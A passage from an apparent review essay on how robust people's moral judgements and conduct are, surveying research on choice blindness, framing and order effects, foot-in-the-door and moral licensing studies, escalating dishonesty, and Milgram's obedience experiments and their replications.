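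It is uncertain how much of this applies to moral attitudes. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* does not test this directly, because remembering which photograph you chose is different from recognizing your own view on surveillance. The paper acknowledges that people may have other reasons to stay silent during a magic trick, such as reluctance to accuse an experimenter standing in front of them, but finds no reason to think that silent noticing happens only at a computer. If it were as common in the park as in Tübingen, the volunteers would have failed to notice about 18% of the moral reversals instead of 53%.

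That figure is probably too low. Hall and colleagues ended by explaining the trick and asking people whether they had suspected anything like it. By then, volunteers could say yes without accusing anyone, and doing so would have made them look observant. Only about 4% of the reversals came to light this way, compared with most of the unmentioned photograph swaps in Tübingen. But volunteers who had just argued against their original answer might also have been embarrassed to admit noticing.

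Whether people noticed the wrong answer matters a great deal for theories of self-knowledge but less for robustness. The Tübingen researchers suggest that some people see the wrong answer, find it acceptable and change their mind. Someone who does that with a moral opinion has changed it without being given a reason, which is a failure of robustness even if they noticed the wrong answer.

### Order and wording

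Philosophers who specialize in ethics should be good at resisting irrelevant influences on their judgments about the cases they teach. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

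People tend to judge Switch more leniently than Push or Drop. But if they see Push or Drop first, many judge Switch more harshly to match. The researchers counted how many people gave both cases the same rating.

| Share rating both cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, everyone | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, everyone | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
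| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists' larger shift may be due to chance, but there was no sign that expertise helped. Philosophers who reported a stable opinion on these problems were no more resistant to order effects than other philosophers. Half of all participants were told to weigh arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond to other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but order affected them just as much.

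Wording had a larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a risky one that might save everyone or no one. Of the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

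One defence of these choices is that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, so the two descriptions would be different gambles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts in framing effects should know the numbers are exact, and that if this reading explained the choices, the wording should have mattered just as much the second time. Instead, people's second answers moved towards what they had chosen under the first wording.

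The order effect is easier to defend. Someone who has just condemned Push and then reads Switch is right to ask whether the two differ, and may honestly conclude that they don't. But they could make their judgments consistent either by judging Switch more harshly or by judging Push more leniently, and whoever picks the first case influences which they do. The effect appeared even in the philosophers, who had had years in which they could think about these cases.

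Order had less effect on whether people endorsed abstract principles. In 2012 the same two researchers had found that it affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. But order made no detectable difference in the larger study, where 59% endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second.

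### How often framing reverses a verdict

A statistically significant effect can still leave most verdicts unchanged. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) uses the published experiments to estimate how many verdicts stay the same. In one experiment, a man selling a car lies about a defect. When participants first read about him lying to a stranger, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% when they read about the friend first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton estimates that a randomly chosen participant had a 78% chance of giving the same verdict under the other order.

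Across the significant effects in her survey, an average of 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same, with a range of 60% to 96%. She thinks 80% is high enough to give people some initial justification for trusting their moral intuitions. She also expects everyday convictions to be steadier than verdicts on strange dilemmas, though some of those verdicts barely changed, such as the view that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others.

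The 80% figure depends on which experiments are counted. Demaree-Cotton left out those that ask people what they would choose, arguing that choosing a course of action is different from judging it morally. This excludes the disaster scenarios, where rewording moved 47% of the philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count these as moral judgements because lives are at stake. A manipulator who wants a policy adopted would hardly care about the distinction between choosing and judging.

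Her method also gives only the minimum share of people whose verdict changed. If a new wording turns 30% of people against an act and 10% in favour of it, the averages differ by only 20 points although 40% have changed their verdict. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups can't accurately measure how many people framing affects. They instead tested four kinds of framing on the same people. This design has to allow for answers that would have changed anyway. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing may change how strongly people hold a verdict without reversing it, which a count of reversals would miss.

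Several frames together are more likely to sway someone than one alone, just as repeated attempts at persuasion are. If each of three independent frames has a 20% chance of deciding someone's verdict, the chance that at least one does is 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and says that nobody had tested how several frames combine. Experimenters usually try one frame at a time, but a persuader can choose the order, wording and example together.

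A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people often hold several stable intuitions that contradict one another. Framing would then determine which intuition comes to mind, rather than shifting judgements at random. If this is right, a persuader can bring out only views that a person already partly holds. That limits manipulation, but it gives little protection to people whose views conflict on an important question.

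### Principles that fit the conclusion

People can also change the principle they appeal to. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked participants whether it was permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a larger number of people. The man's name suggested a white American (Chip Ellsworth III) for some participants and a Black American (Tyrone Payton) for others. Liberals were more willing to endorse sacrificing Chip than Tyrone, on the principle that saving more lives justifies the sacrifice. More conservative participants showed no such difference.

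In another experiment, conservatives accepted unintended civilian deaths in war more readily when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American. Liberals showed no significant difference there. Each group applied a general principle more readily when it supported the conclusion they preferred.

When Uhlmann and colleagues showed the same people both versions in turn, liberals were biased in their first verdict and then repeated it for the second. They apparently did not want to defend treating Chip and Tyrone differently, though they could have argued that race is relevant, given the history of whose lives Americans have treated as expendable. A persuader can exploit this by starting with a case where the audience already likes the conclusion, getting them to state the principle, and then applying it to a case they would otherwise have judged differently.

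### Effects that shrank

Some famous evidence that irrelevant influences change moral views has not held up. In a 2011 experiment with 57 participants, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found that people who drank something bitter judged moral offences more harshly than people who drank something sweet or neutral. Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in several laboratories with 1,137 participants for *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020) and found little or no effect. Their result is consistent with Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis of incidental disgust. A bad taste or smell probably does little to change people's moral judgments.

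The evidence that arguing against one's own view changes attitudes is more mixed. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who freely argue for something they reject feel an uncomfortable conflict, and relieve it by moving their opinion towards what they said. People who had no choice can blame the experimenter, so their opinions should move less. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse, some wrote one without being given much choice, and others wrote on a neutral topic.

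Whether people were free to refuse made no significant difference, which counts against the standard explanation. But people who had written against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written on the neutral topic. Producing arguments for a position may move people towards it whether or not they feel responsible for doing so. This fits the extra shift that Strandberg and colleagues found when people explained an answer they had accepted by mistake. Being moved in this way isn't necessarily a weakness, because someone writing for the other side may come across a good argument they had never considered.

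### What rationalization might be for

Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that rationalization is usually useful, though it looks like a plain defect when the answer being explained is false. People act from habit, instinct and social norms as well as from reasoning. Habits, instincts and norms don't work by setting out beliefs and weighing them, but they often contain good information. Habits reflect past rewards and punishments, instincts reflect evolution, and norms reflect what other people have learned. When people invent the beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they put some of that information into a form they can reason with.

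Suppose a woman has never read her partner's diary, simply because she grew up in a family where nobody did such things. When asked why, she says that he needs somewhere to be honest without an audience. Her explanation is false, because that thought had nothing to do with her restraint. But he may well need such a place, and the thought can help her later with a question her upbringing never covered, such as whether to look at the messages on his phone. This is why Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction.

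His argument gives us less reason to conclude that reasons are worthless because they came after the behaviour. It also depends on where the behaviour came from. A person who explains a habit that has survived years of experience can probably learn something from it. The volunteers in the park may have been doing the same thing when they explained their reversed answers, but those answers came from a slip of paper glued to a clipboard and contained no information about whether governments should read people's email.

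## Field experiments on small requests followed by large ones

The volunteers in the park defended answers they had never given. People's real actions might influence them in a similar way, because someone who has just agreed to a small favour may find it harder to refuse a bigger one. Psychologists call asking for the small favour first the foot-in-the-door technique. If it worked well on moral matters, a manipulator could lead people to acts they would have refused if asked directly, without offering any reason for them.

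### The household inventory and the yard sign

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), which reports two experiments in California. In the first, a caller asked housewives in Palo Alto to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every household product. Of the women who had received no earlier call, 22.2% agreed, compared with 52.8% of those whom the caller had asked eight questions about soap three days before.

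Two further groups helped to show what mattered about the first call. When the caller had only described his organization, 27.8% later agreed to the inventory. When women had said they would answer the soap questions but the caller never asked them, 33.3% did. Each group had 36 women, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates across all four groups was 11 people. About a third of the women who were asked the soap questions refused to answer, and none of them later agreed to the inventory. Freedman and Fraser still counted them in their group's rate, so that group's higher rate is not a result of excluding unhelpful people.

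In the second experiment, someone made a small request to most of the householders. Two weeks later, a different person from a different organization went door to door asking all the householders to put up a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. A photograph showed the sign hiding much of an attractive house.

| Earlier request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
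| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None | 16.7% |

The bottom two rows are the most surprising. Almost three times as many people agreed to host an ugly sign about driving after being asked to sign a petition about the beauty of California, though the petition has no bearing on that decision. They had never met the second visitor, so they can't have felt they owed that person anything. But each group had only 19 to 25 people, so the rates are rough.

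### A smaller effect in later experiments

No one has matched those results since. Beaman and colleagues combined 120 experimental groups in 1983 and found a weak effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the reverse. One of the reversals was Fish and Kaplan's *Does a "Foot-in-the-Door" Get You in or out?* (1974), in which a small first request, if it had any effect, made the 151 people studied less willing to grant the larger one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, put the effect at r = .17 even under the best conditions and found that it occurred only when the topic was prosocial, such as helping a charity.

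For two groups of equal size, that correlation, r, is the difference between their compliance rates divided by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall compliance rate. Suppose a third of the people who hear only the large request agree to it. An r of .17 then means that about half of those who first heard a small request agree, because the difference is 0.167, p is 0.417, and 0.167 ÷ (2 × 0.493) is about 0.17. If only 16.7% would agree without a first request, as in the yard sign experiment, the same r raises the rate to about 31%, well below the 47% and 76% in that experiment.

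*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), the newest synthesis, is somewhat more favourable. It pooled 37 results from experiments in which both requests were for help of some kind. The effect was g = 0.44 (g is d with a small correction for sample size), which would raise a rate of 33% to about 53%. It cites several earlier meta-analyses that also found the effect, including Pascual and Guéguen's (2005). But half of the 37 results came from samples of 74 people or fewer, and one of the checks for unpublished null results suggested that some were missing. The synthesis also left out every study that made the second request in a separate session, so its estimate doesn't cover delays like those in California.

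Direct replications have been less successful. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports repeating the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and overall compliance had fallen. The technique probably makes some people more compliant, at least when the cause is good and the second request comes soon, but the famous figures don't reliably indicate how many.

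### Self-perception, consistency and commitment

Freedman and Fraser thought that a person who grants a small request may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". This anticipated self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour when they see no outside cause for it. Two rival explanations are that people want to act consistently, whatever they think of themselves, and that agreeing to something makes them feel committed to continuing.

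The self-perception explanation has some indirect support. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, cites experiments in which the technique worked less well if people had been paid for the first favour or if a disabled person had asked for it, both of which gave them an obvious outside reason for saying yes. Direct tests have mostly failed to find a change in self-image. The exception he knows of is a 2003 experiment by Burger and Caldwell. People who had just written a short statement in support of the homeless rated themselves as more altruistic, and those ratings predicted whether they agreed to help several days later. However, filling in the questionnaire about altruism may itself have led people to see themselves as altruistic.

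Dolinski's main objection is that people receive many other requests between the two in the experiment. He asked 12 students to keep a diary of every request anyone made of them, and another 12 to send a text message each time. The diary group recorded 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them, while the text message group recorded 11.8 and granted 62%. At those rates, a woman in Palo Alto would have received about 30 other requests in the three days after the soap questions, and refused at least six. If she had inferred what kind of person she was from each answer she gave, her self-image would have changed several times before the second call. The objection is somewhat weaker because many of the requests the students recorded were trivial, such as being asked the time, and few people would draw conclusions about their character from those. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition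 of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still defends the theory, and suggests that there may be two versions of the technique that work in different ways.

If granting a request makes people see themselves as helpful, refusing one should make them see themselves as unhelpful. Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested this in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They telephoned some people with a request to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would grant, and others with a request to answer 50, which they expected everyone to refuse. A different organization then asked for answers to 30 questions. Of the people who had received the small request, 51.9% agreed, compared with 21.9% of those who had received the large one and 33.3% of those who had received no earlier call. This is the pattern self-perception predicts. However, only 32 people heard the large request first,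 and if about four more of them had agreed, their rate would have matched that of the controls, so the difference between these two groups could easily be chance.

Another compliance technique, door-in-the-face, seems to show the opposite. The persuader opens with a request so large that people refuse, then asks for something smaller. *50 year review of the door-in-the-face message strategy* (2025) finds that this raises agreement slightly (r = .14) and has an even smaller effect on what people actually do (r = .08). *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a successful replication with 410 people on a campus in Cologne. The usual explanation is that the smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return.

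The two findings may be compatible. Snyder and Cunningham's second caller came from a different organization, so the second request was not a concession that people might feel they should return. Dillard and colleagues also found that door-in-the-face works only when the second request comes soon after the first, as expected if people are responding to a concession. But together the findings count against any simple rule that people repeat whatever they did last. Resisting is also harder because a persuader can start with a request either smaller or larger than the real one.

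Studies have given little support to other predictions of self-perception theory. A more demanding first favour should reveal more about a person's character and so have a larger effect, but the 1984 meta-analysis found no such relationship. Ferguson and colleagues adjusted for other differences between studies and found no detectable difference in the effect when the first good deed was real rather than imagined, or when it belonged to the same area of life as the second. Their categories were crude, since some real favours take almost no effort.

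Consistency seems to matter to some people and not others. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* reports two experiments with 280 undergraduates in total. Reminding students of their earlier helpfulness made those who valued consistency more likely to grant the second request. In the second experiment, the same reminder made students who cared little about consistency less likely to grant it. Commitment alone was apparently not enough either. The women who agreed to answer the soap questions but never got to answer them had committed themselves as much as the others, yet only 33.3% of them accepted the inventory. This is weak evidence, however, because each group had only 36 women.

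*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) concludes that six processes are at work, including these three and reactance, the urge to resist pressure. That could well be true, and it would explain why the results vary so much. But because some of the six processes increase compliance and others reduce it, together they can explain almost any result after the fact.

### When a good deed excuses a bad one

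The theory of moral licensing predicts that people will behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned the right to. In the experiment that made the idea famous, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some people the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. Those people were then more willing to say that a job would suit a man better than a woman, or a white person better than a Black person.

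The original study found an effect of d = 0.87. A replication with 3,286 people across many laboratories found d = 0.15. FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a later attempt, *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), as a failed replication because it found no consistent effect.

Estimates of moral licensing have also shrunk in the wider literature. In 2015, *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* combined 91 studies and estimated the effect at d = 0.31. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. The review included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing, so it left out foot-in-the-door experiments that could have counted against the effect. Kuper and Bott later reanalysed the data with better corrections for publication bias and found that the true effect might be zero.

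Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds of study. They found licensing only when the second act was bad, such as cheating (g = 0.25). This effect fell to about zero after correction, although they warn that such corrections can overshoot. When the second act was good and the study was not a foot-in-the-door experiment, the first deed made almost no difference (g = 0.03). They point out that every study they found from before 2001 used the foot-in-the-door technique, so earlier researchers may have seen licensing and left it unpublished because it looked like a failed experiment.

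Whether participants are observed may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, finds a medium effect when other people could observe the participants (g = 0.51) and none when they could not (g = −0.01). If this holds up, licensing depends more on what people think others will let them get away with than on a change in what they believe is right. A persuader who flatters someone about their past good deeds would then be giving them an excuse that matters mainly when others are watching.

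### Dishonesty in small steps

None of the requests in the California experiments was wrong to grant, so the experiments didn't test whether the technique can get people to do things they morally object to. The most relevant experiments on that question are on dishonesty that grows gradually.

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues paid people for problems they claimed to have solved. For some, the reward for cheating rose in steps over three rounds, while for others it jumped to its highest level in the last round. People cheated for the highest reward about twice as often when it had risen gradually. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people excuse each small offence and then apply the excuse to the next. Garrett and colleagues (2016) found that when lying paid, people also told bigger lies over repeated rounds without anyone prompting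 them to.

Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the reverse with bribery. In four experiments using a bidding game, people were more likely to pay a severe bribe when the opportunity came all at once than when they had already committed smaller acts of corruption. One large offence may be easier to excuse than a string of small ones. The game differs from Welsh's task, so this isn't a direct replication, but it shows that small dishonest acts don't always make larger ones more likely.

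Ferguson and colleagues' second meta-analysis supports the same caution. Across 18 results, people who had done, recalled or imagined something bad were no more likely to do something else bad in the same session (g = −0.02). The plausible range was −0.28 to 0.24, which doesn't rule out a modest tendency in either direction. Most of these studies also did not raise the stakes step by step.

Gradual change may also affect people who are only judging. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) had participants play auditors who approved or rejected another person's estimates of the money in a jar. Participants approved inflated estimates more often when the inflation grew gradually than when it appeared suddenly. If auditors compare each estimate with the previous one instead of with the jar, they never see an increase large enough to object to. This would be a failure of deliberation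 in a stricter sense than anything in the yard sign experiment, because the auditors' task was to judge. The result needs independent confirmation, particularly since Harvard found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies.

Research on cheating has a poor replication record more generally. In a 2008 experiment, people who could cheat claimed to have solved fewer puzzles than other participants if they had just been thinking about the Ten Commandments. When 25 laboratories repeated it for the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, the reminder had no clear effect, and the small difference they found was in the opposite direction. The experiment did not involve escalation, but it used the same kind of self-reported score as many experiments on escalating dishonesty.

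### What a yes can show

An earlier request to sign a petition about litter has no bearing on whether to put a driving sign on one's lawn, so it is a slip in conduct if people who received that request agree to the sign at a different rate from people who didn't. In the worked example, where the rate rises from 33% to 50%, the first request changed the answer of at least 17 people in 100. That increase would greatly benefit a charity that telephones thousands of people, but someone trying to persuade one particular person would still fail half the time.

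These figures are much weaker evidence about moral judgement, because Freedman and Fraser recorded what people agreed to, not what they thought. The experiments also didn't vary how good the reasons for the sign were, so they provide no uptake rate. People who had signed a petition might have refused a sign with a false or hateful message as readily as anyone else.

Some of those who agreed may have reasoned well. A caller who asks eight harmless questions and then hangs up politely has given a little evidence that the organization can be trusted in the house. This can't explain the yard sign result, because the second visitor was a stranger from another group. But if the technique needs a prosocial topic, as Dillard and colleagues found, it may work mainly by drawing on values people already hold. It would then be better at getting people to do more for causes they approve of than at getting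 them to act against their conscience. Testing whether it can make people act against their conscience requires a request that participants themselves think is wrong, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where the shocks rose 15 volts at a time.

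## Experiments on obedience and conformity

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, a man with no power to punish the participants told them to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. Many participants thought the order was wrong, and many of those who obeyed said aloud that they wanted to stop. The results are therefore stronger evidence about conduct than about moral judgement, although many people take them as proof that ordinary consciences give way to authority.

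### The shock generator

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers and labourers, for what they thought was a study of memory. He paired each man with a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. The two drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher". The experimenter, a high school biology teacher in a gray technician's coat, then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

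The participant sat at a panel of 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". A real 45-volt shock convinced him that the machine worked. He read out word pairs and tested the learner, who gave about three wrong answers for every right one. After each mistake, the participant had to announce the voltage and press the switch, moving one switch higher each time. The learner received no shocks. At 300 volts, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that.

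When a participant hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four fixed replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused after the fourth, the session ended. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped at 300 and nine more by 375, but the other 26 (65%) continued to the maximum of 450.

Hardly anyone had expected this result. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a detailed description of the experiment predicted that 1.2% of people would reach the last switch, and Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* reports that psychiatrists estimated about one in a thousand. *Why resisting social pressure is harder than you think* (2025) describes a study in which more than 400 adults predicted how they and others would behave in a similar situation, and underestimated how likely they themselves were to obey. People's calm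 judgments about such a situation are therefore a poor guide to how they will act in it.

The men who obeyed were often in distress. They sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. One businessman pressed his fist to his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", then obeyed to the end. His moral judgement seems to have been sound, but he didn't act on it.

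### Distance, absence and dissent

The 65% figure comes from one of 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Across those versions, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) obeyed. The rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
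| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
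| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

When nobody told participants to increase the shocks (bottom row), almost none of them gave the maximum shock. This rules out the idea that they secretly enjoyed hurting the learner.

A shock hurts the learner just as much when the participant is in another room as when they are across a table, so much of the difference between 62.5% and 30% obedience looks like a lapse in conduct. Participants who are closer do have better evidence of the learner's pain, which is relevant. The effect of the experimenter's absence is harder to justify. He left instructions to continue and a telephone number, so the scientific case for the shocks was unchanged, but obedience fell by about two thirds. According to Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, some participants told the experimenter over the telephone that they were raising the voltage while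 they kept using the lowest switch.

Strong reasons to stop sometimes had little effect on whether participants obeyed. In one version, the learner mentioned heart trouble before the experiment began and complained about it later, but 26 of 40 participants still went to 450 volts. In a repeat with different actors, 20 of 40 did. Haslam and colleagues found that the learner's vulnerability made no difference once they accounted for the other features of each version, though they note that the usual script already contained some complaints about his heart.

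The two fellow teachers who refused were confederates. They showed participants that someone could refuse and that others thought refusing was right, but told them nothing new about the shocks. A manipulator who wants obedience would therefore benefit from keeping people apart.

None of these rates measures how often people obey harmful orders in ordinary life. Milgram chose the versions to find out what raised or lowered obedience, so the average rate across them has no natural meaning. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, cites historical research suggesting that he refined his procedure until it produced high compliance. This is a good reason not to treat 65% as a fact about human nature, but it also makes the experiment a better guide to worst-case robustness, since a real manipulator would refine the procedure too.

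### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full experiment, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner in most versions first demands to be released. In the version Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went on to the end. A participant's choice at 150 volts therefore gives a reasonable idea of what they would have done later.

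Burger tested 70 adults, 40 of them in the basic version of the experiment. Of those 40, 70% were ready to continue after the learner demanded to be released, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment. If 79% of those ready to continue had gone to the end, as in Milgram's experiment, full obedience would have been about 55%, compared with Milgram's 65%. The other 30 participants first watched a confederate refuse at 90 volts, and 63% of them were still ready to continue. One early refusal apparently reduced obedience much less than two refusals in the middle of the experiment did, though Burger's participants also had less time to follow the example.

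Dariusz Doliński and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Poland with 80 people, half of them women. *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017) reports that 90% pressed the last of ten switches. Tomasz Grzyb, one of the researchers, told IBTimes UK that participants said they wanted to stop because the learner was screaming, but they "just pressed the next switch and the next one" (*Would you unwillingly deliver a painful electric shock to another person*).

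The Polish study's 90% figure is less alarming than the headlines suggest, because it is the share of participants who pressed the tenth switch, and everyone in Milgram's 1963 study pressed that switch. Smith says the switch was 450 volts, but the Polish team later described it as 150 volts. The 90% figure also isn't directly comparable with Burger's 70%, because Burger counted people who were willing to continue after the learner had demanded to be let out.

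Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, removed that demand to reduce stress. They pointed out that Milgram's "teachers" never taught anything, so they had half of their 80 participants spend eight minutes helping the learner memorize syllables before testing him. Of these real teachers, 22.5% refused to press all ten switches, compared with 10% of the people who only tested him. This difference of five people could be due to chance, but the experimenter also had to prod the teachers significantly more often. In another recent study by Grzyb's team, described in PsyPost's *People will follow harmful orders regardless of an authority figure's gender*, the experimenter's gender made no difference.

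### Departures from the script and doubts about the shocks

Recordings of Milgram's experiments show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods in the published procedure, according to Haslam and colleagues. Without this extra pressure, some participants whom Milgram classified as defiant would presumably have stopped sooner, and some whom he classified as obedient might have stopped.

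*Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (PsyPost, 2026) describes an analysis in *Political Psychology* which found that seemingly obedient participants also broke the rules of the memory study most of the time. The researchers argue that this turned the sessions into unauthorized violence. If someone keeps pressing the switches but no longer runs the memory test properly, the shocks serve no scientific purpose, and "obedience" describes only part of what the person is doing.

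A more serious objection is that many participants may not have believed the shocks were real. If so, they did nothing they thought was wrong. Gina Perry and three colleagues examined this in 2020 using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than those with doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) adds that, in 91 conversations recorded just after the sessions, most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner wasn't really being harmed.

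The Stream quotes Perry as saying that participants who believed the shocks were real were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. It also claims that half of the participants guessed the shocks were fake, which is wrong. In the questionnaire results that Milgram published in 1974, 56% fully believed in the shocks, 24% thought they were probably real, and only 14% thought they were probably or certainly fake. Combining these results with the overall obedience rate gives the following estimates.

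| What participants said they had believed | Share of participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks certainly or probably real | 80% | about 40% |
| Not sure | 6% | about 44% |
| Shocks probably or certainly fake | 14% | about 63% |

On these figures, 60% of believers defied the experimenter, compared with 37% of disbelievers, so believers were 1.6 times as likely to defy. Perry's "two and a half times" matches the ratio of the odds (60 to 40 against 37 to 63), which makes the difference sound larger.

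Doubt therefore explains some of the obedience but far from all of it, since about 37% of the people who fully believed in the shocks still continued to 450 volts. Milgram's defenders add that disbelief can't easily explain the trembling and nervous laughter. They also point out that participants answered the questionnaire after learning that the shocks were fake. By then, those who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember having doubts, so the doubts they reported may be rationalizations.

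Other experiments have removed the doubt about whether the shocks are real. In 1972 Charles Sheridan and Richard King told 26 students to give real shocks to a puppy they could see, and 20 obeyed to the end. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, has volunteers take turns giving each other real shocks on command. Obeying is a much smaller wrong in her experiment, though, because the shocks are only mildly painful and each victim also gives them. Grzyb and Dolinski report that none of their 80 participants doubted that the shocks were real.

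### Whether the participants were deliberating

In his 1974 book, Milgram proposed that people obey because they enter an "agentic state" under authority. They stop feeling responsible for what they do and see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. On this account, they may think hard about how to do the task but no longer about whether to do it. The 92.5% obedience rate when another person pressed the switch fits this explanation, since those participants could easily feel that the shocks weren't their doing.

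Other evidence fits the idea of an agentic state less well. People who have handed over responsibility should be calm, but FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter, notes that many participants were concerned enough to try to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read it out. When Milgram asked participants to divide up responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had fully obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that people may have blamed themselves only afterward.

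The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in his scientific cause. People who harm others "are not zombies who follow orders without thinking", Haslam told the University of Queensland (2014). If they are right, the participants did deliberate. They weighed the learner's pain against the value of the research, and got the answer wrong partly because Milgram had lied to them about the research. This would be manipulation by trickery, which works on someone who reasons well from a false premise.

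One argument for Haslam and Reicher's view is that the fourth prod, the only one that is plainly an order, always led to refusal, whereas milder appeals to the experiment often worked. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that the fourth prod broke a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. This explains recent replications well, because they do make that promise, but Milgram's 1963 paper mentions only a promise that participants could keep the money whatever happened. *Participants go further for 'hard' science studies* (Young, 2024) reports newer support for Haslam and Reicher's view, finding that people were more willing to follow harmful instructions from researchers whose work seemed more scientific.

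However, the value of the cause doesn't seem to be essential to obedience. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were taking part in a marketing study instead of scientific research, and held some sessions away from a university. Neither change significantly affected obedience. Milgram also found no clear difference when he moved his experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport. Obedience did fall sharply when the experimenter left the room, but it isn't obvious why his absence would have made the research seem so much less valuable.

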